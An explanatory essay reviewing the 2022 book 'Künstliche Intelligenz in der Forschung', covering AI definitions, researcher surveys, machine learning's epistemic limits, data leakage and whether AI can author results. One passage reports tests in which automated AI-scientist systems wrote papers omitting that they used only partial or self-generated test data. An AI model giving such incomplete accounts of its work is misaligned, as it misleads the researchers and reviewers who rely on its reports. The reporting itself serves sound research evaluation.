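# "Künstliche Intelligenz in der Forschung" (2022): Carl Friedrich Gethmann and co-authors on AI in science

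## What is this study, and what did its authors mean by AI?

*Künstliche Intelligenz in der Forschung* ("Artificial Intelligence in Research", 2022), by Gethmann, Buxmann and colleagues, is an open-access book in German about how AI affects scientific research. Its eight authors come from philosophy, computer science, ergonomics, law and technology assessment, the attempt to judge a technology's consequences early enough to shape it. They ask whether machine learning changes what counts as scientific knowledge, whether people will remain central to research or become marginal, and which rules research with AI needs.

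### The project and its authors

The book came out of a project called DiA, short for "Digital Working Worlds in Research and Development", at the IQIB, an institute for innovation research in Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler, south of Bonn. The working group started in 2018 and met every month or two for three years. Its members came from different disciplines and worked towards one joint text, a method the IQIB inherited from its predecessor, the Europäische Akademie. The group discussed the state of research with eight outside experts, including the particle physicist Peter Mättig and the climate researcher Hans von Storch. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) paid for the project. Mark Azzam of the DLR's think tank initiated the commission and was also one of the eight experts.

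Gethmann, a philosopher at the University of Siegen, chaired the group. He works on the philosophy of language and logic and on applied questions in medicine, the environment and technology. He directed the Europäische Akademie from 1996 to 2012 and sat on the German Ethics Council from 2013 to 2021.

"Künstliche Intelligenz in der Forschung" presents its results as the view of the whole group but names who is responsible for each chapter. The software engineer Bernhard Humm, the information-systems researcher Peter Buxmann and Jan Schmidt, a physicist turned philosopher, are responsible for chapter 2, on the basics of AI and its uses in particle physics, climate research and medicine. Gethmann is responsible for chapter 3, on whether AI can replace researchers, and Schmidt for chapter 4, on how AI changes the understanding of science. The ergonomist Verena Nitsch and Buxmann are responsible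 for chapter 5, on working life, and the lawyer Indra Spiecker genannt Döhmann for chapter 6, on regulation. All eight, including the project's coordinators Stephan Lingner and Julia Distelrath, are responsible for the introduction, the conclusions and the recommendations.

Gethmann and his co-authors concentrate on publicly funded research, because of its special role in society, and on fields that base their claims on experiments, namely the natural, life and engineering sciences and medical research. They chose this focus for practical reasons and do not rule out conclusions for other disciplines.

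Springer published Gethmann and colleagues' book in 2021, although the imprint is dated 2022. According to the preface, it reflects the state of knowledge in January 2021, nearly two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Spiecker genannt Döhmann's chapter goes slightly past that date, covering the European Commission's draft AI regulation of April 2021. Published reviews of the book are hard to find.

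### The definition, and two ways of building AI

There is no generally accepted definition of AI, so Gethmann and his colleagues wrote their own, close to one from the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense. They define artificial intelligence as the ability of computer systems to solve, on their own, tasks tailored to them that had until now required human abilities because of their complexity. The words "until now" mean that what counts as AI can change as machines improve. The words "tailored to them" matter more for what follows, because they limit the definition to tasks that someone has fitted to the system. The group adds that a system with such abilities is not intelligent and only solves certain demanding tasks.

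Humm, Buxmann and Schmidt (2022) show the same restraint in their chapter on the basics, *Grundlagen und Anwendungen von KI*. They put "learning", "thinking" and "knowing" in quotation marks when they speak of machines, and they avoid the plural "artificial intelligences" because it suggests persons. They also object to calling AI systems "algorithms", since an algorithm differs from an AI system as a recipe differs from a dinner.

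Machine learning, the approach behind most of the recent excitement about AI, finds regularities in data and uses them to predict or classify, without anyone writing the rules by hand. The chapter's example is a program that sorts patients into "has cancer" and "does not have cancer". Developers test it by comparing its output with real diagnoses. The program correctly flags 150 patients with cancer and misses 11; it correctly clears 300 healthy patients and wrongly flags 60. It therefore finds about 93 percent of the cancers (150 of 161), but only about 71 percent of its alarms are right (150 of 210). Developers can tune it to raise fewer false alarms, but it will then usually miss more cancers. Which error is worse is a medical question that can't be settled from the data.

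A learning program's results depend on the examples it is trained on. Humm and colleagues describe programs that estimate, for American courts, how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. These programs learn from arrest records, so they predict another arrest rather than another offence. Where the police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others, people who offend there are more likely to be arrested, and the programs' predictions reproduce that imbalance.

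Several guests told the working group that AI was not new, since neural networks and similar methods had existed for decades. Humm and colleagues agree that the methods are old but reply that conditions had changed, with far more data, cheap computing power, better techniques (above all deep learning) and free software tools.

In knowledge-based AI, by contrast, human experts write down facts and rules in a form that both people and computers can read. The classic example is the expert system of the 1970s and 1980s. It keeps its facts and if-then rules in a knowledge base. An inference engine selects which rules to apply, and in what order, and draws conclusions. An explanation component shows the user how the system reached them. Many newer systems store their facts as a network of concepts. A small medical network might record that chemotherapy treats cancer and that immunotherapy treats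 both cancer and allergies.

Machine learning copes with noise and uncertainty, but most of its methods are black boxes, meaning that people cannot follow how the input leads to the output. Knowledge-based systems can give reasons, but experts have to build and maintain them at great cost. Humm and colleagues therefore place their hopes in hybrids of the two, which they link to explainable AI, the research that tries to make the outputs of machine learning traceable for people.

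Something like these hybrids now exists, though hardly in the form Humm and colleagues had in mind. *Research with AI Agents* (Lotz and Wenzel, 2026), a survey for pathologists from the Fraunhofer Institute for Digital Medicine, describes agents, which are language models that plan their own subtasks and use outside tools such as search engines, databases and program code. For harder calculations, an agent can write and run a small program instead of producing the number directly from the model, which reduces errors. One such system for cancer care calls specialised image-analysis models, searches databases and cites a source for each intermediate step. The facts are stored outside the learned model, where people can check them, much as Humm and colleagues wished, but the reasoning is still done by the learned model, without rules written by experts.

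### One application, one purpose

Humm and colleagues tell the history of AI as boom and bust. The enthusiasm of the 1960s to 1980s ended when image-processing systems for self-driving cars could not distinguish an open manhole from a shadow. The market collapsed, and an "AI winter" then lasted until the early 2000s. They saw similar hype around 2020 and thought it quite possible that disappointment would bring another winter.

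Humm and colleagues base their scepticism on a distinction between weak and strong AI. They write that all existing applications are weak, because engineers build each one for a single purpose, such as recognising faces or playing chess. Machine learning does not change this, since the purpose stays the same until engineers change the software. A self-driving car will never start playing chess by itself. Strong AI would be a system that develops beyond its original purpose without human involvement, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom had predicted. Humm and colleagues knew of no approach to building such a system and saw no evidence that it was possible. They write that very few researchers or practitioners expected it in the foreseeable future.

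The statement about single purposes was already doubtful at the book's cut-off date. GPT-3, which OpenAI had presented in 2020, could translate, answer questions and do simple sums from a few written examples, without separate engineering for each task. By 2026 the statement is plainly wrong. The same kind of language model searches literature, drafts text, writes software and analyses data, and the user changes its purpose by typing a new request. Lotz and Wenzel treat this as a practical difficulty. A laboratory can validate an instrument once because its function is fixed, but an agent for research questions gets a different task with every call, and how to validate it is an open question. The group's own definition also fits poorly, because a general-purpose model solves many tasks that nobody tailored to it.

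Chapter 2 defines strong AI as AI that extends beyond its original purpose and develops without people. General-purpose models meet the first condition, so it is no longer true that there is no known way to build systems that go beyond their original purpose. As for the second, the agents that Lotz and Wenzel describe plan their own steps, but researchers still set their questions. The chapter raised a new AI winter only as a possibility, and it has not come. Researchers' use of AI has instead risen steeply.

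### The survey of 2019

The group wanted data before writing about working life, because few studies of digital work had covered researchers. RWTH Aachen, the technical university where Nitsch works, coordinated a survey in 2019. Vera Rick, Distelrath and Nitsch questioned 166 researchers in and around North Rhine-Westphalia, at universities, universities of applied sciences and institutes such as the DLR and Fraunhofer. Engineers and computer scientists made up 62 percent, people from the humanities and social sciences 23 percent, and natural scientists only 15 percent, even though the book is mainly about the experimental sciences. Nitsch and Buxmann report no response rate in their chapter.

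The respondents did not agree on what AI was. Most did not count search engines or data-mining tools as AI, and about one in five did not count machine learning either. The survey team then gave them a definition, looser than the group's own, in which a program has AI if it shows properties of human intelligence such as seeing, learning or planning. By this definition, only about a quarter said they did not work with AI. But use was light, mostly under ten hours a week, and lightest in the humanities and social sciences. Nitsch and Buxmann report the hours but are vague about what people used AI for. Most of those who answered a question about their hopes named smoother processes.

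Respondents viewed AI favourably but not uncritically. Only 23 percent thought that AI delivers objective results, and 39 percent said that it produces results they cannot directly follow. Fewer than half answered the open questions, and 8 percent of those who did expected job losses in science. The 21 people who used AI for more than half the working week worried much less than the rest about their scientific autonomy and about standards of good practice. Nitsch and Buxmann warn against reading too much into so small a group, and they point out that people choose to use tools they find useful. Opinions might worsen if AI becomes compulsory in practice, as e-mail has.

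On working conditions the questions concerned digital technology in general:

- 67 percent said that it blurs the line between work and private life, though few found this a source of conflict.
- 58 percent saw a gain in productivity, and as many saw better results.
- 48 percent could arrange their time more freely, and 46 percent felt freer in their decisions.
- About a quarter felt more time pressure.
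- 92 percent thought themselves competent enough to use the tools, and 91 percent had learned by trying things out; only 15 percent had taken training from their employer.

Nitsch and Buxmann call the survey a snapshot that will soon be out of date, and say its sample is too selective to support claims about the whole profession. The survey also predates the Covid-19 pandemic, so its answers on working from home only describe the situation before then.

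In June 2024, Marina Chugunova and colleagues ran a far larger German survey of staff at the Max Planck and Fraunhofer societies, and received 6,215 complete responses from researchers. According to the Max-Planck-Institut für Innovation und Wettbewerb's *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research* (2025), 22.2 percent never used AI for work. That is close to the quarter found in 2019, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because the earlier definition included things like face recognition, while the later respondents probably thought first of chatbots. The surveys differ in how people used AI. By 2024, a quarter of researchers used it at least daily, most commonly to test ideas, write code and draft papers.

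The later team also tested respondents' skill by asking them to write a prompt that would get a language model to identify a visual phenomenon in a picture, and 21 percent succeeded. In 2019, 92 percent of respondents had felt competent with digital tools in general. The two questions are not the same, but the comparison suggests that self-assessment was a poor guide to skill.

Researchers' use of AI has kept rising since. The publisher Wiley's survey of more than 2,400 researchers worldwide found that 84 percent used AI in 2025, up from 57 percent in 2024 (summarised in Research Information's *Researchers' AI expectations undergo "significant reality check"*). *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering Research Landscape* (2026) reports that 74 percent of the responding researchers used generative AI for research. The samples and questions differ too much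 to combine the figures into one trend, but none of them suggests an AI winter.

### Which research tasks can a machine take over?

There was little evidence on researchers themselves, so Nitsch and Buxmann reason from studies of "knowledge work", in which people contribute what they know rather than physical strength. They see research as a special case of knowledge work that is independent, has uncertain outcomes, involves a lot of communication, and mixes routine and creative tasks.

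Researchers in this field usually assume that a machine can take over a task if a computer program can describe and carry out all of it, so jobs with more routine work are more exposed. The psychologist Winfried Hacker makes a finer distinction. He argues that a machine can replace people where clear rules for processing the information exist, and in principle also where someone can state useful rules of thumb, but not where a solution must be found and neither the goal nor the way to reach it is given. The Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne named three human strengths that technology would not replace soon: perception combined with fine manual skill, social intelligence and creative intelligence. Michael Webb of Stanford compared job descriptions with the wording of AI patents and found that work that breaks new ground, such as new scientific projects, is less exposed.

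Nitsch and Buxmann therefore expect a gradual shift, like the one from driver assistance to self-driving cars, with AI taking on a growing share of literature searches, standard texts and administration. They expect people to keep doing the creative thinking and innovation for the foreseeable future, and say researchers need not fear that AI will take over their work.

The first half of that forecast was right, and if anything too modest. The half about creativity has held up less well. In the journal paper on the 2024 survey, Chugunova, Harhoff and colleagues find that researchers often use AI for primary and creative tasks. Lotz and Wenzel describe SPARK, a pathology system from Cologne in which a language model formulated hypotheses about relevant features of tissue and turned them into working code. The results could predict a genetic property of tumours. The model searched a narrow space,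 built from a few cell types and tissue regions that pathologists had marked beforehand, but proposing hypotheses is still the kind of work that the chapter reserved for people. In a survey by the publisher Elsevier, which Cursor's *Elsevier reports* covers, many researchers used AI mainly to find and summarise literature and preferred to do the creative work themselves, though this preference does not show what the systems can do. Manual skill has remained more of a barrier to automation, since laboratory work is so far only partly automated.

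Lotz and Wenzel also draw the dividing line differently from Nitsch and Buxmann, who had asked whether anyone can spell out the procedure. For Lotz and Wenzel, agents save the most effort where people can check the result against a criterion fixed in advance, even if the work requires inventiveness. Program code is the clearest case, because automatic tests show whether it behaves as it should. Whether anyone can test the result now looks like the better question, and it explains why machines took over some demanding work before some dull work.

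Nitsch and Buxmann's warning about partial automation has held up well. They argue that as a system does more, the people working with it find it harder to see what it is doing and to catch its mistakes. Those people may keep the authority to decide but lose the competence to do so. Lotz and Wenzel report the same danger among pathologists, who tend to confirm an automated system's decisions. They add that this matters for training, because someone who has never designed an analysis cannot judge whether an agent is doing one properly.

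## Can science rely on results from machine learning?

In chapter 4, Schmidt argues that the answer depends on what one expects from science. He distinguishes four expectations: predictions, experiments that anyone can repeat, strict tests of claims, and explanations. Engineers tend to care most about predictions and repeatable effects, and physicists and biologists about tests and explanations, but Schmidt holds that every empirical discipline accepts all four as standards. In his view, machine learning strengthens prediction, makes some experiments unnecessary, changes how researchers test models, and contributes little to explanation.

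### Four understandings of science

Scientists have traditionally used knowledge of a thing to predict what it will do. The nineteenth-century philosopher Auguste Comte's motto was "know in order to foresee". A learning program needs no such knowledge of its object, only data about the past and people who understand statistics and programming. Schmidt takes this contrast from the statistician Leo Breiman, who described two cultures of statistics in 2001. Statisticians in the traditional culture assume that a certain kind of process produced the data, and fit a model of that process. Breiman preferred to treat the process as unknown and train an algorithm until it predicts well. Schmidt expects theories to remain the "gold standard" and calls machine learning a "silver standard" for cases without a usable theory. He adds in a footnote that the system must stay much the same between the collection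 of the data and the predicted event, so a forecast based on earlier data may be worthless after a catastrophe.

Experiments have been central to science since Francis Bacon in the early seventeenth century, and Schmidt thinks they remain indispensable for understanding. But in much applied research, people only need a diagnosis or forecast they can act on, and observation plus machine learning is often enough to provide one. This helps most where experiments are impossible, as with the climate, or unethical, as they sometimes are in medicine. Experiments still supply the best training data, because researchers control how the data arise. Biologists can also get ideas for new experiments from patterns that a program finds in gene sequences.

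In 2008 Chris Anderson announced the "end of theory" in the magazine *Wired*, arguing that with enough data, researchers could let algorithms find patterns and stop forming hypotheses. Schmidt points out that they would then have nothing left to test. He agrees with Anderson only about strongly applied fields. In other fields, machine learning helps researchers make discoveries, such as 50 new planets in old astronomical data, but they still justify their claims by theory. Schmidt also describes a way to test models of very unstable systems, where a point-by-point comparison with measurements fails. Researchers simulate the model, let a program extract characteristic patterns from the simulation, extract the same kind of patterns from real measurements, and compare the two sets of patterns.

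Schmidt rejects outright Anderson's further claim that "correlation is enough". In parts of Germany in the 1950s, the number of storks correlated with the number of births, but breeding storks would not have raised the birth rate. A chance correlation like this is useless for both action and prediction, because nothing makes it persist. A program that predicts reliably must therefore be using correlations with some causal regularity behind them. Schmidt sees machine learning as a bet that such regularities exist and that people can exploit them without knowing what they are. It depends on causality but does not provide an explanation, which would require a theory or at least a mechanism.

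This argument works better for prediction than for action, and another of Schmidt's footnotes shows why. Studies find that sexually active people live longer, but good health may cause both. A program could use sexual activity to predict lifespan quite reliably, because the link through health is stable. But someone who changed their habits because of that forecast might gain nothing. So a good forecast suggests some causal structure behind the data but doesn't show where to intervene. Finding that out takes an experiment or a causal theory, so medicine probably needs more experiments than Schmidt suggests.

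### Systems with weak regularities

Schmidt attributes the success of machine learning to its strength with systems in which a tiny difference at the start can lead to a completely different outcome, such as the weather, traffic, stock markets and living bodies. In a pendulum clock, a small push makes a small difference, but in these systems similar causes need not have similar effects. Schmidt calls this "weak causality". Such systems still follow laws, but researchers often cannot find them. Even where they know the laws, as they do for flowing air and water, they cannot calculate far ahead, because small errors in the starting values grow too fast.

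Unstable systems still contain some order that can be found. In the 1960s and 1970s, mathematicians and physicists tried to predict roulette from acoustic data and developed methods for detecting hidden regularities in such systems. Schmidt sees machine learning as the continuation of that work with more data and faster computers.

Humm and colleagues give the example of a program that detects eddies in the South China Sea from daily changes in sea level. It finds an average of 28 anticyclonic and 54 cyclonic eddies a year (the two kinds turn in opposite directions). Researchers can collect these statistics without a theory of each eddy and then use them to study the regional climate. According to Humm and colleagues, climate researchers insist that programs alone cannot produce an understanding of the regional climate.

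Particle physicists have used machine learning for more than thirty years, and their practice is the best argument in the book for trusting it. At the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator at CERN near Geneva, detectors record particle collisions and produce millions of terabytes of data. Physicists can recognise a Higgs boson only by a characteristic pattern in the detector signals, and most signals come from something else. So they first simulate collisions using the standard model, the accepted theory of elementary particles. They use these simulations to train a neural network to tell relevant patterns from irrelevant ones before applying it to real data. This helped them find the Higgs boson in 2012. The method depended on knowledge of the object, since physicists had predicted the particle in the 1960s and theory supplied the training examples.

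A network trained in this way is little help in finding what the theory leaves out, such as dark matter. Physicists have therefore become interested in programs that search for unusual patterns without labelled examples, though Humm and colleagues thought that much of this still lay in the future. They also report that particle physicists spend part of their research time validating the programs, and that these physicists want to fit a correlation or a classification into a theory rather than accept it as a final result.

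### What exactly is opaque?

A neural network has no secret parts. Its developers can read every number in it and follow every calculation. What they lack, according to Schmidt, is an overview. He follows the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who wrote in 2004 that researchers can trace the single steps of a computer simulation and still not see why a certain input leads to a certain output. Schmidt draws four consequences for machine learning:

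- Nobody can predict what a program will do without running it.
- Results can be hard to reproduce, because tiny disturbances in the input may change the output.
- There is no general way to check whether the program worked correctly.
- Nobody can reconstruct the result as a chain of causes.

A little noise in an image can make a program classify a tiger as a cat, or a tumour as a harmless deposit of fat. Schmidt thinks that such limits come from the mathematics of the networks, which are as nonlinear as the systems they model, and that nobody can remove these limits entirely.

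Some of this goes too far. An ordinary classifier whose parameters stay fixed after training gives practically the same output for the same input. Sensitivity to small changes is a real weakness, but a different problem from irreproducibility. Schmidt also describes machine learning as a new type of technology whose rules keep changing. The rules do change during training, and in some systems during use, but not in a typical classifier in a laboratory. People can also test a program they don't understand by comparing its answers with known cases.

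Florian Boge, a philosopher of science in Dortmund, distinguishes two gaps in our knowledge of AI systems in Science Media Center Germany's *Einfluss künstlicher Intelligenz auf den Forschungsprozess* (2025), the transcript of a press briefing. People may not know how a system works, which also happens with large simulations. With machine learning, they may also not know what the system has learned about the world, which might be something scientists would like to know. Boge gives the example of AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. In one study, researchers gave it artificial structures together with a single sequence. Its uncertainty was high for impossible structures and low for plausible ones, so it may have learned some of the physics of proteins, which nobody had put in.

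Explainable AI tries to recover this kind of information. Schmidt warns that "explaining" means less here than in physics, because the methods make a result more traceable but do not derive it from laws. He called their prospects controversial, and the briefing of October 2025 suggests that they still vary greatly from case to case. One method, symbolic regression, looks for a formula that captures what a network has learned. Clara Schoeder, who develops drugs in Leipzig, described how researchers change AlphaFold's input and see how the output changes. Many proteins switch between two shapes, and researchers are trying to find out why they can sometimes get AlphaFold to produce both but usually can't. It helps that AlphaFold learned from only about 200,000 proteins and that biochemists already understood the problem fairly well. According to Boge, particle physicists in Aachen have not been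 able to explain why a fairly simple program, a decision tree, works extremely well with descriptions of a detector that make no physical sense to them.

### What a test score leaves open

The cancer program from chapter 2 shows how much testing can establish without any explanation. Humm and colleagues give only the four counts, which cover 521 patients. The percentages below follow from those counts but are not in the book.

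| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (patients sorted correctly) | 150 + 300 of 521 | 86.4% |
| Precision (alarms that are right) | 150 of 210 | 71.4% |
| Recall (cancers found) | 150 of 161 | 93.2% |
| Specificity (healthy patients cleared) | 300 of 360 | 83.3% |

Humm and colleagues write that the program classifies healthy patients relatively well, citing 300 correct all-clears against 11 wrong ones. But those 11 patients had cancer, so the 300 should instead be compared with the 60 healthy patients who got a false alarm. The program misclassified one healthy patient in six.

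Accuracy alone can mislead, since a program that declared everybody healthy would classify 69 percent of these patients correctly but miss every cancer. Precision depends on how common cancer is among the people tested. Almost a third of the patients in the example have it. If only one person in a hundred had it and the program's error rates stayed the same, then among 10,000 people the program would find 93 of the 100 cancers and give 1,650 healthy people a false alarm, so only about 5 percent of its alarms would be right.

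The figures also don't measure whether the data were any good. Humm and colleagues distinguish three kinds of bias. Label bias means that the data record something other than what people want to know, as with the arrest records in the reoffending programs. Feature bias means that the same information predicts an outcome better for some groups than for others. Suppose long-term unemployment goes with reoffending in general but not among Hispanic Americans. The program will still apply the general rule and overestimate the risk that unemployed Hispanic prisoners will reoffend. Sample bias arises when the training data do not represent the people on whom the program is used, for example if developers train it on data from one state and courts use it nationwide.

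Testers can find feature bias by scoring each group separately, and sample bias by testing the program where courts will use it. Label bias is harder to catch, because the test data usually contain the same wrong labels. For example, if the labels record arrests instead of crimes, a program that predicted every arrest correctly would get a perfect score even if it predicted crime badly.

A test can also fail because of data leakage, in which information from the test gets into the training. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* compares this to giving away the answers before an exam. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) includes duplicates across the training and test data, and the same people appearing in both, among the forms of leakage. If a cancer program's developers used some of a patient's scans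 for training and others for testing, the program could score well by recognising the patient.

### Errors in published research

In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) surveyed the literature and counted 294 papers in 17 fields that were affected by leakage. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by its May 2024 update. One oncology paper had appeared in *Nature* and collected more than 600 citations before anyone found the error.

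These numbers only include papers that somebody checked, so they are not an error rate for science as a whole. Most of the fields on the list are medical, probably because medical researchers check each other's work more. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, Kapoor and Narayanan call the total a vast underestimate. They write that in many fields, researchers who look systematically for leakage find it in most of the studies they sample.

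More recent work gives no sign that the problem has gone away. *scicode-lint* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by van de Mortel and van Wingen that 45 percent of the brain-scan studies in one meta-analysis used procedures consistent with leakage, though this does not prove that leakage occurred in each of them. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) describes leakage as a persistent problem that is hard to detect because it need not cause any visible error during training; often the only sign is a result that looks too good.

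*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) reports on tests of AI systems that carry out experiments and write papers about them. The researchers randomly falsified 20 or 30 percent of the labels in the test data, so a program that had learned the true rule should score only about 80 or 70 percent, and a much higher score would be suspicious. One of the systems, The AI Scientist v2, showed no leakage of the kinds they had defined. But some of the papers the systems wrote did not disclose that the tests had used only part of the data, or data that the system had newly generated.

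Reviewers can find most of these errors without understanding the network's inner workings. With the data and the code, for example, they can discover that the same patients appear in both training and testing. Many of the proposed remedies also concern the research procedure. In *Science has an AI problem. This group says they can fix it*, Lyon (2024) reports on 19 researchers who drew up 32 best practices for science based on machine learning.

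### Can validation replace transparency?

Breiman's position suggests that science can rely on results from machine learning. If a program has been right about many cases outside its training data, people have good reason to trust its next answer, however it works internally. Medicine already works partly like this. Schmidt himself notes that medical researchers accept a cause or the effect of a vaccine when it shows up reliably in large numbers of cases, even if they do not yet understand the mechanism in detail. AlphaFold also supports Breiman's position, since researchers had looked for physical models of protein folding for about fifty years with, as Boge put it, very limited success by comparison.

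Mario Krenn, a physicist in Tübingen, described an even clearer case at the briefing. His group's programs have designed gravitational wave detectors that appear to be much more sensitive than those designed by people. Physicists can check this by calculating the properties of the finished designs with established methods, but after studying the designs for six months, they still did not understand why they work.

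Krenn's example is a favourable one, though, because physicists know the equations that a detector obeys and so have an independent check. In chemistry, he said, simulations are often unreliable, so researchers increasingly have robots make the material and measure it. In biology, he considers it impossible to calculate the answer from basic equations.

The book's case for transparency starts with quality control. Schmidt argues that if nobody can trace how a result came about and it is also hard to reproduce, the traditional checks no longer work and errors only come to light in use. For Gethmann, a claim counts as knowledge only if someone can defend it against doubts. Humm and colleagues add that hardly any doctor or patient would accept a treatment recommendation if they could not see where it came from.

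The strongest evidence against relying on machine learning would be programs that pass tests for the wrong reason. Boge described an early image classifier that seemed to recognise Russian tanks but was relying on the pixelation in their pictures. Researchers call this a Clever Hans error, after a horse that seemed able to count but was watching its trainer for signals. More pictures from the same collection would not have exposed the mistake, but testing the classifier on sharp pictures of Russian tanks would have. Explainable AI can help people think of a test like that.

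Part of the dispute goes away if one separates the transparency of the model from that of the research. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) restates an argument by Haibe-Kains and colleagues that a model's outputs cannot count as scientific results unless others have access to the code and data. Validation cannot replace this access, because others need it to check the validation for leakage. Understanding the network itself is less essential. A forecast can be reliable even though nobody can explain it, if the data are open, the situation is stable and researchers have tested the program on new cases from the place where people will use it. Schmidt's worry about quality control seems too strong for such cases.

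The answer is different if the aim is to understand something. Schmidt wants machine learning to supplement science that looks for theories and warns against letting it replace such science, partly because he thinks useful applications depend on theory in the long run. Boge speaks of a loss of knowledge if machines can predict things that people can't understand, and thinks there may be fundamental limits to what people can learn from a system that has found a new theory. Krenn, whose own programs produce such results, called the six months with the detector designs extremely frustrating. He hopes for AI systems that can teach people an unfamiliar solution by breaking it down into concepts they know, but said in October 2025 that none existed yet.

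## Can an AI system be the author of a scientific result?

In chapter 3, Gethmann argues that an AI system cannot author a scientific result. He grants that machines can take over parts of research but holds that only people can make a scientific claim and answer for it, so AI cannot fully replace researchers. His argument explains well why somebody has to answer for a result, but it underestimated what machines would be able to do, especially in mathematics.

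### From promises to knowledge

Gethmann begins with the phrase "digital agents", which makes the tool itself the actor. If AI is a tool, the person using it remains the actor, even if that person's role changes. Gethmann accepts talk of a machine's "autonomy" only as a metaphor, because developers set the rules it runs on, and it stays within them even when it learns.

Gethmann understands an action as an attempt to achieve a purpose, not as the effect of a cause. An observer may describe what somebody does as a chain of causes, but people who act are not reporting on themselves. For example, someone who says "I promise to visit you tomorrow" takes on an obligation, whereas someone who says "Someone promises to visit you tomorrow" at most reports a promise. The promise succeeds only if the speaker sets about keeping it, while the report only has to be reliable. Gethmann concludes that nobody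 can translate the first kind of utterance into the second without losing something.

Gethmann calls a being an originator of actions (*Handlungsurheber*) if others can attribute an act to it as its own and hold it to account for that act. He holds that neither animals nor devices are originators, and points to how people treat them. People blame or correct a person who gives wrong directions, but they return, repair or replace a navigation device that makes the same mistake. He writes that nobody will ever put a robot on trial, however "intelligent" it is.

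He then turns to knowledge. On a common definition, people know something if they are convinced of it and it is true. Gethmann objects that "being convinced" is no clearer than "knowing", and that the definition suggests, without argument, a reality independent of any way of establishing it. His own definition is roughly this:

*X knows that p if X can justify p to every Y.*

On this view, knowledge is the outcome of a public exchange, not a private state of mind. He calls this exchange a justification discourse (*Begründungsdiskurs*). A proponent asserts something and thereby declares a readiness to justify it. An opponent may doubt the assertion, which means asking for a justification, and ends the exchange by accepting or rejecting the assertion. The parties may be individuals or groups, and one person can play both roles.

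Asserting, doubting and agreeing are actions. Devices do not originate actions, so they cannot take part in the exchange and therefore cannot know anything. They can only support people who do. Gethmann concedes that machines can replace and even surpass people in partial functions such as memory, with fewer faults and greater capacity.

### Is the conclusion built into the definitions?

Gethmann writes that an AI device cannot be an originator *a priori*, that is, before anyone looks at what such devices do. But the promise example shows only that performing an act differs from reporting one, not who is able to perform it. To exclude machines, he needs a further premise, that only human beings can occupy the speaker's position. His best support for it is the practice of blaming people and repairing devices.

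There is a reason for that practice, since blame makes sense towards someone who can understand it, bear a penalty and act differently next time. A chatbot that apologises for an error and repeats it in the next conversation has not taken on any obligation. But this reason rests on what such a system lacks, and engineers might one day supply some of it, for instance a lasting memory of commitments. People have also extended responsibility before, as when the law holds companies liable although no company has a body or a mind. An argument from practice can therefore support the claim that AI systems cannot be authors now, but hardly the claim that they never could be.

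Gethmann has a second line of attack, against functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, no matter what it is made of. He thinks AI researchers took over three assumptions from it, and he rejects all three:

- **Intelligence is measurable.** Gethmann replies that nobody can measure the importance of a friendship or the despair of a sick person. A functionalist can agree and ask what this has to do with proving a theorem.
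- **Intelligence needs no body.** Gethmann replies that people do not own their bodies but are their bodies, which is why torture attacks a person and not a possession. This is a strong reason to treat people and machines differently, but it doesn't show that research requires a living body.
- **The same stimulus produces the same response.** Gethmann replies that identical devices react identically, whereas even genetic twins do not. But two copies of a learning program also react differently once developers have trained them on different data, and functionalists count such internal differences as well as the stimulus.

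His appeal to mathematics is weaker still. In the 1930s Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable and cannot prove its own consistency. Gethmann takes this to show that algorithms have a limit that human intelligence exceeds. The standard objection, raised by the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1960, is that nobody has shown that people do better. A person can see that Gödel's unprovable statement is true only by assuming that the system is consistent, and the system can also prove that the statement follows from this assumption. For complicated systems, people often don't know whether the assumption holds. Gödel's theorem also doesn't show that any particular open problem can be solved only by humans.

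### Judgement that no rule supplies

The rest of chapter 3 is about scientific practice and relies less on definitions. Gethmann starts with what he calls the Bacon project, in which scientists experiment on nature to free people from natural and social constraints. Following the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, he traces the idea of a cause to the experience of bringing something about. On this view, only a being that acts for purposes can check whether a program serves the right ones. The argument seems right about purposes but is less convincing about causes, because a laboratory robot that changes one factor and measures the result produces the same evidence as a technician who does so.

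Gethmann then argues that forecasts from large amounts of data give only probabilities, and that any individual may be an exception. Even if musical talent were correlated with stomach cancer, he writes, a doctor could infer almost nothing from this about a particular patient. He infers that doctors, judges, teachers and researchers must make the final assessment themselves. The warning is sound, but it applies to people too, since a doctor's experience also comes from other patients. His main example is also wrong. He says that weather forecasts rest on past data and not on causal explanations, but weather services have calculated them from the laws of physics for decades.

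The best of these arguments is about testing theories. The philosopher Karl Popper advised scientists to try to refute their hypotheses instead of proving them, and hoped for a fixed procedure that would even measure how well a hypothesis had stood up. Gethmann explains that this failed because the same observations fit many theories and logic does not determine which observations matter. In standard logic, "all ravens are black" is equivalent to "whatever is not black is not a raven", so a white swan confirms it. Scientists dismiss the swan because they judge it irrelevant. They also have to judge which mathematical method suits a model of cloud formation, because no methodology determines that choice. Gethmann concludes that people cannot hand the testing of hypotheses over to computers, because it takes experience, inventiveness, a fine touch, an overview and skill in communication.

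But he has shown only that nobody can write the procedure down. That counts against a program made of explicit rules, but a learning program can pick up patterns of judgement from examples, partly as students do. Experiments have to determine how well it does this, and the pathology system that proposed its own hypotheses about tumours suggests that it can succeed at least within a narrow field.

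### A proof found with a machine

A later case in mathematics is a hard test of the chapter. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The conjecture, made in 1859, is that all the non-trivial zeros of a certain function lie on one line, which would limit how far the number of primes can differ from its expected value. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge described discovering the proof while "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model. The release consisted of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and had no accompanying paper.

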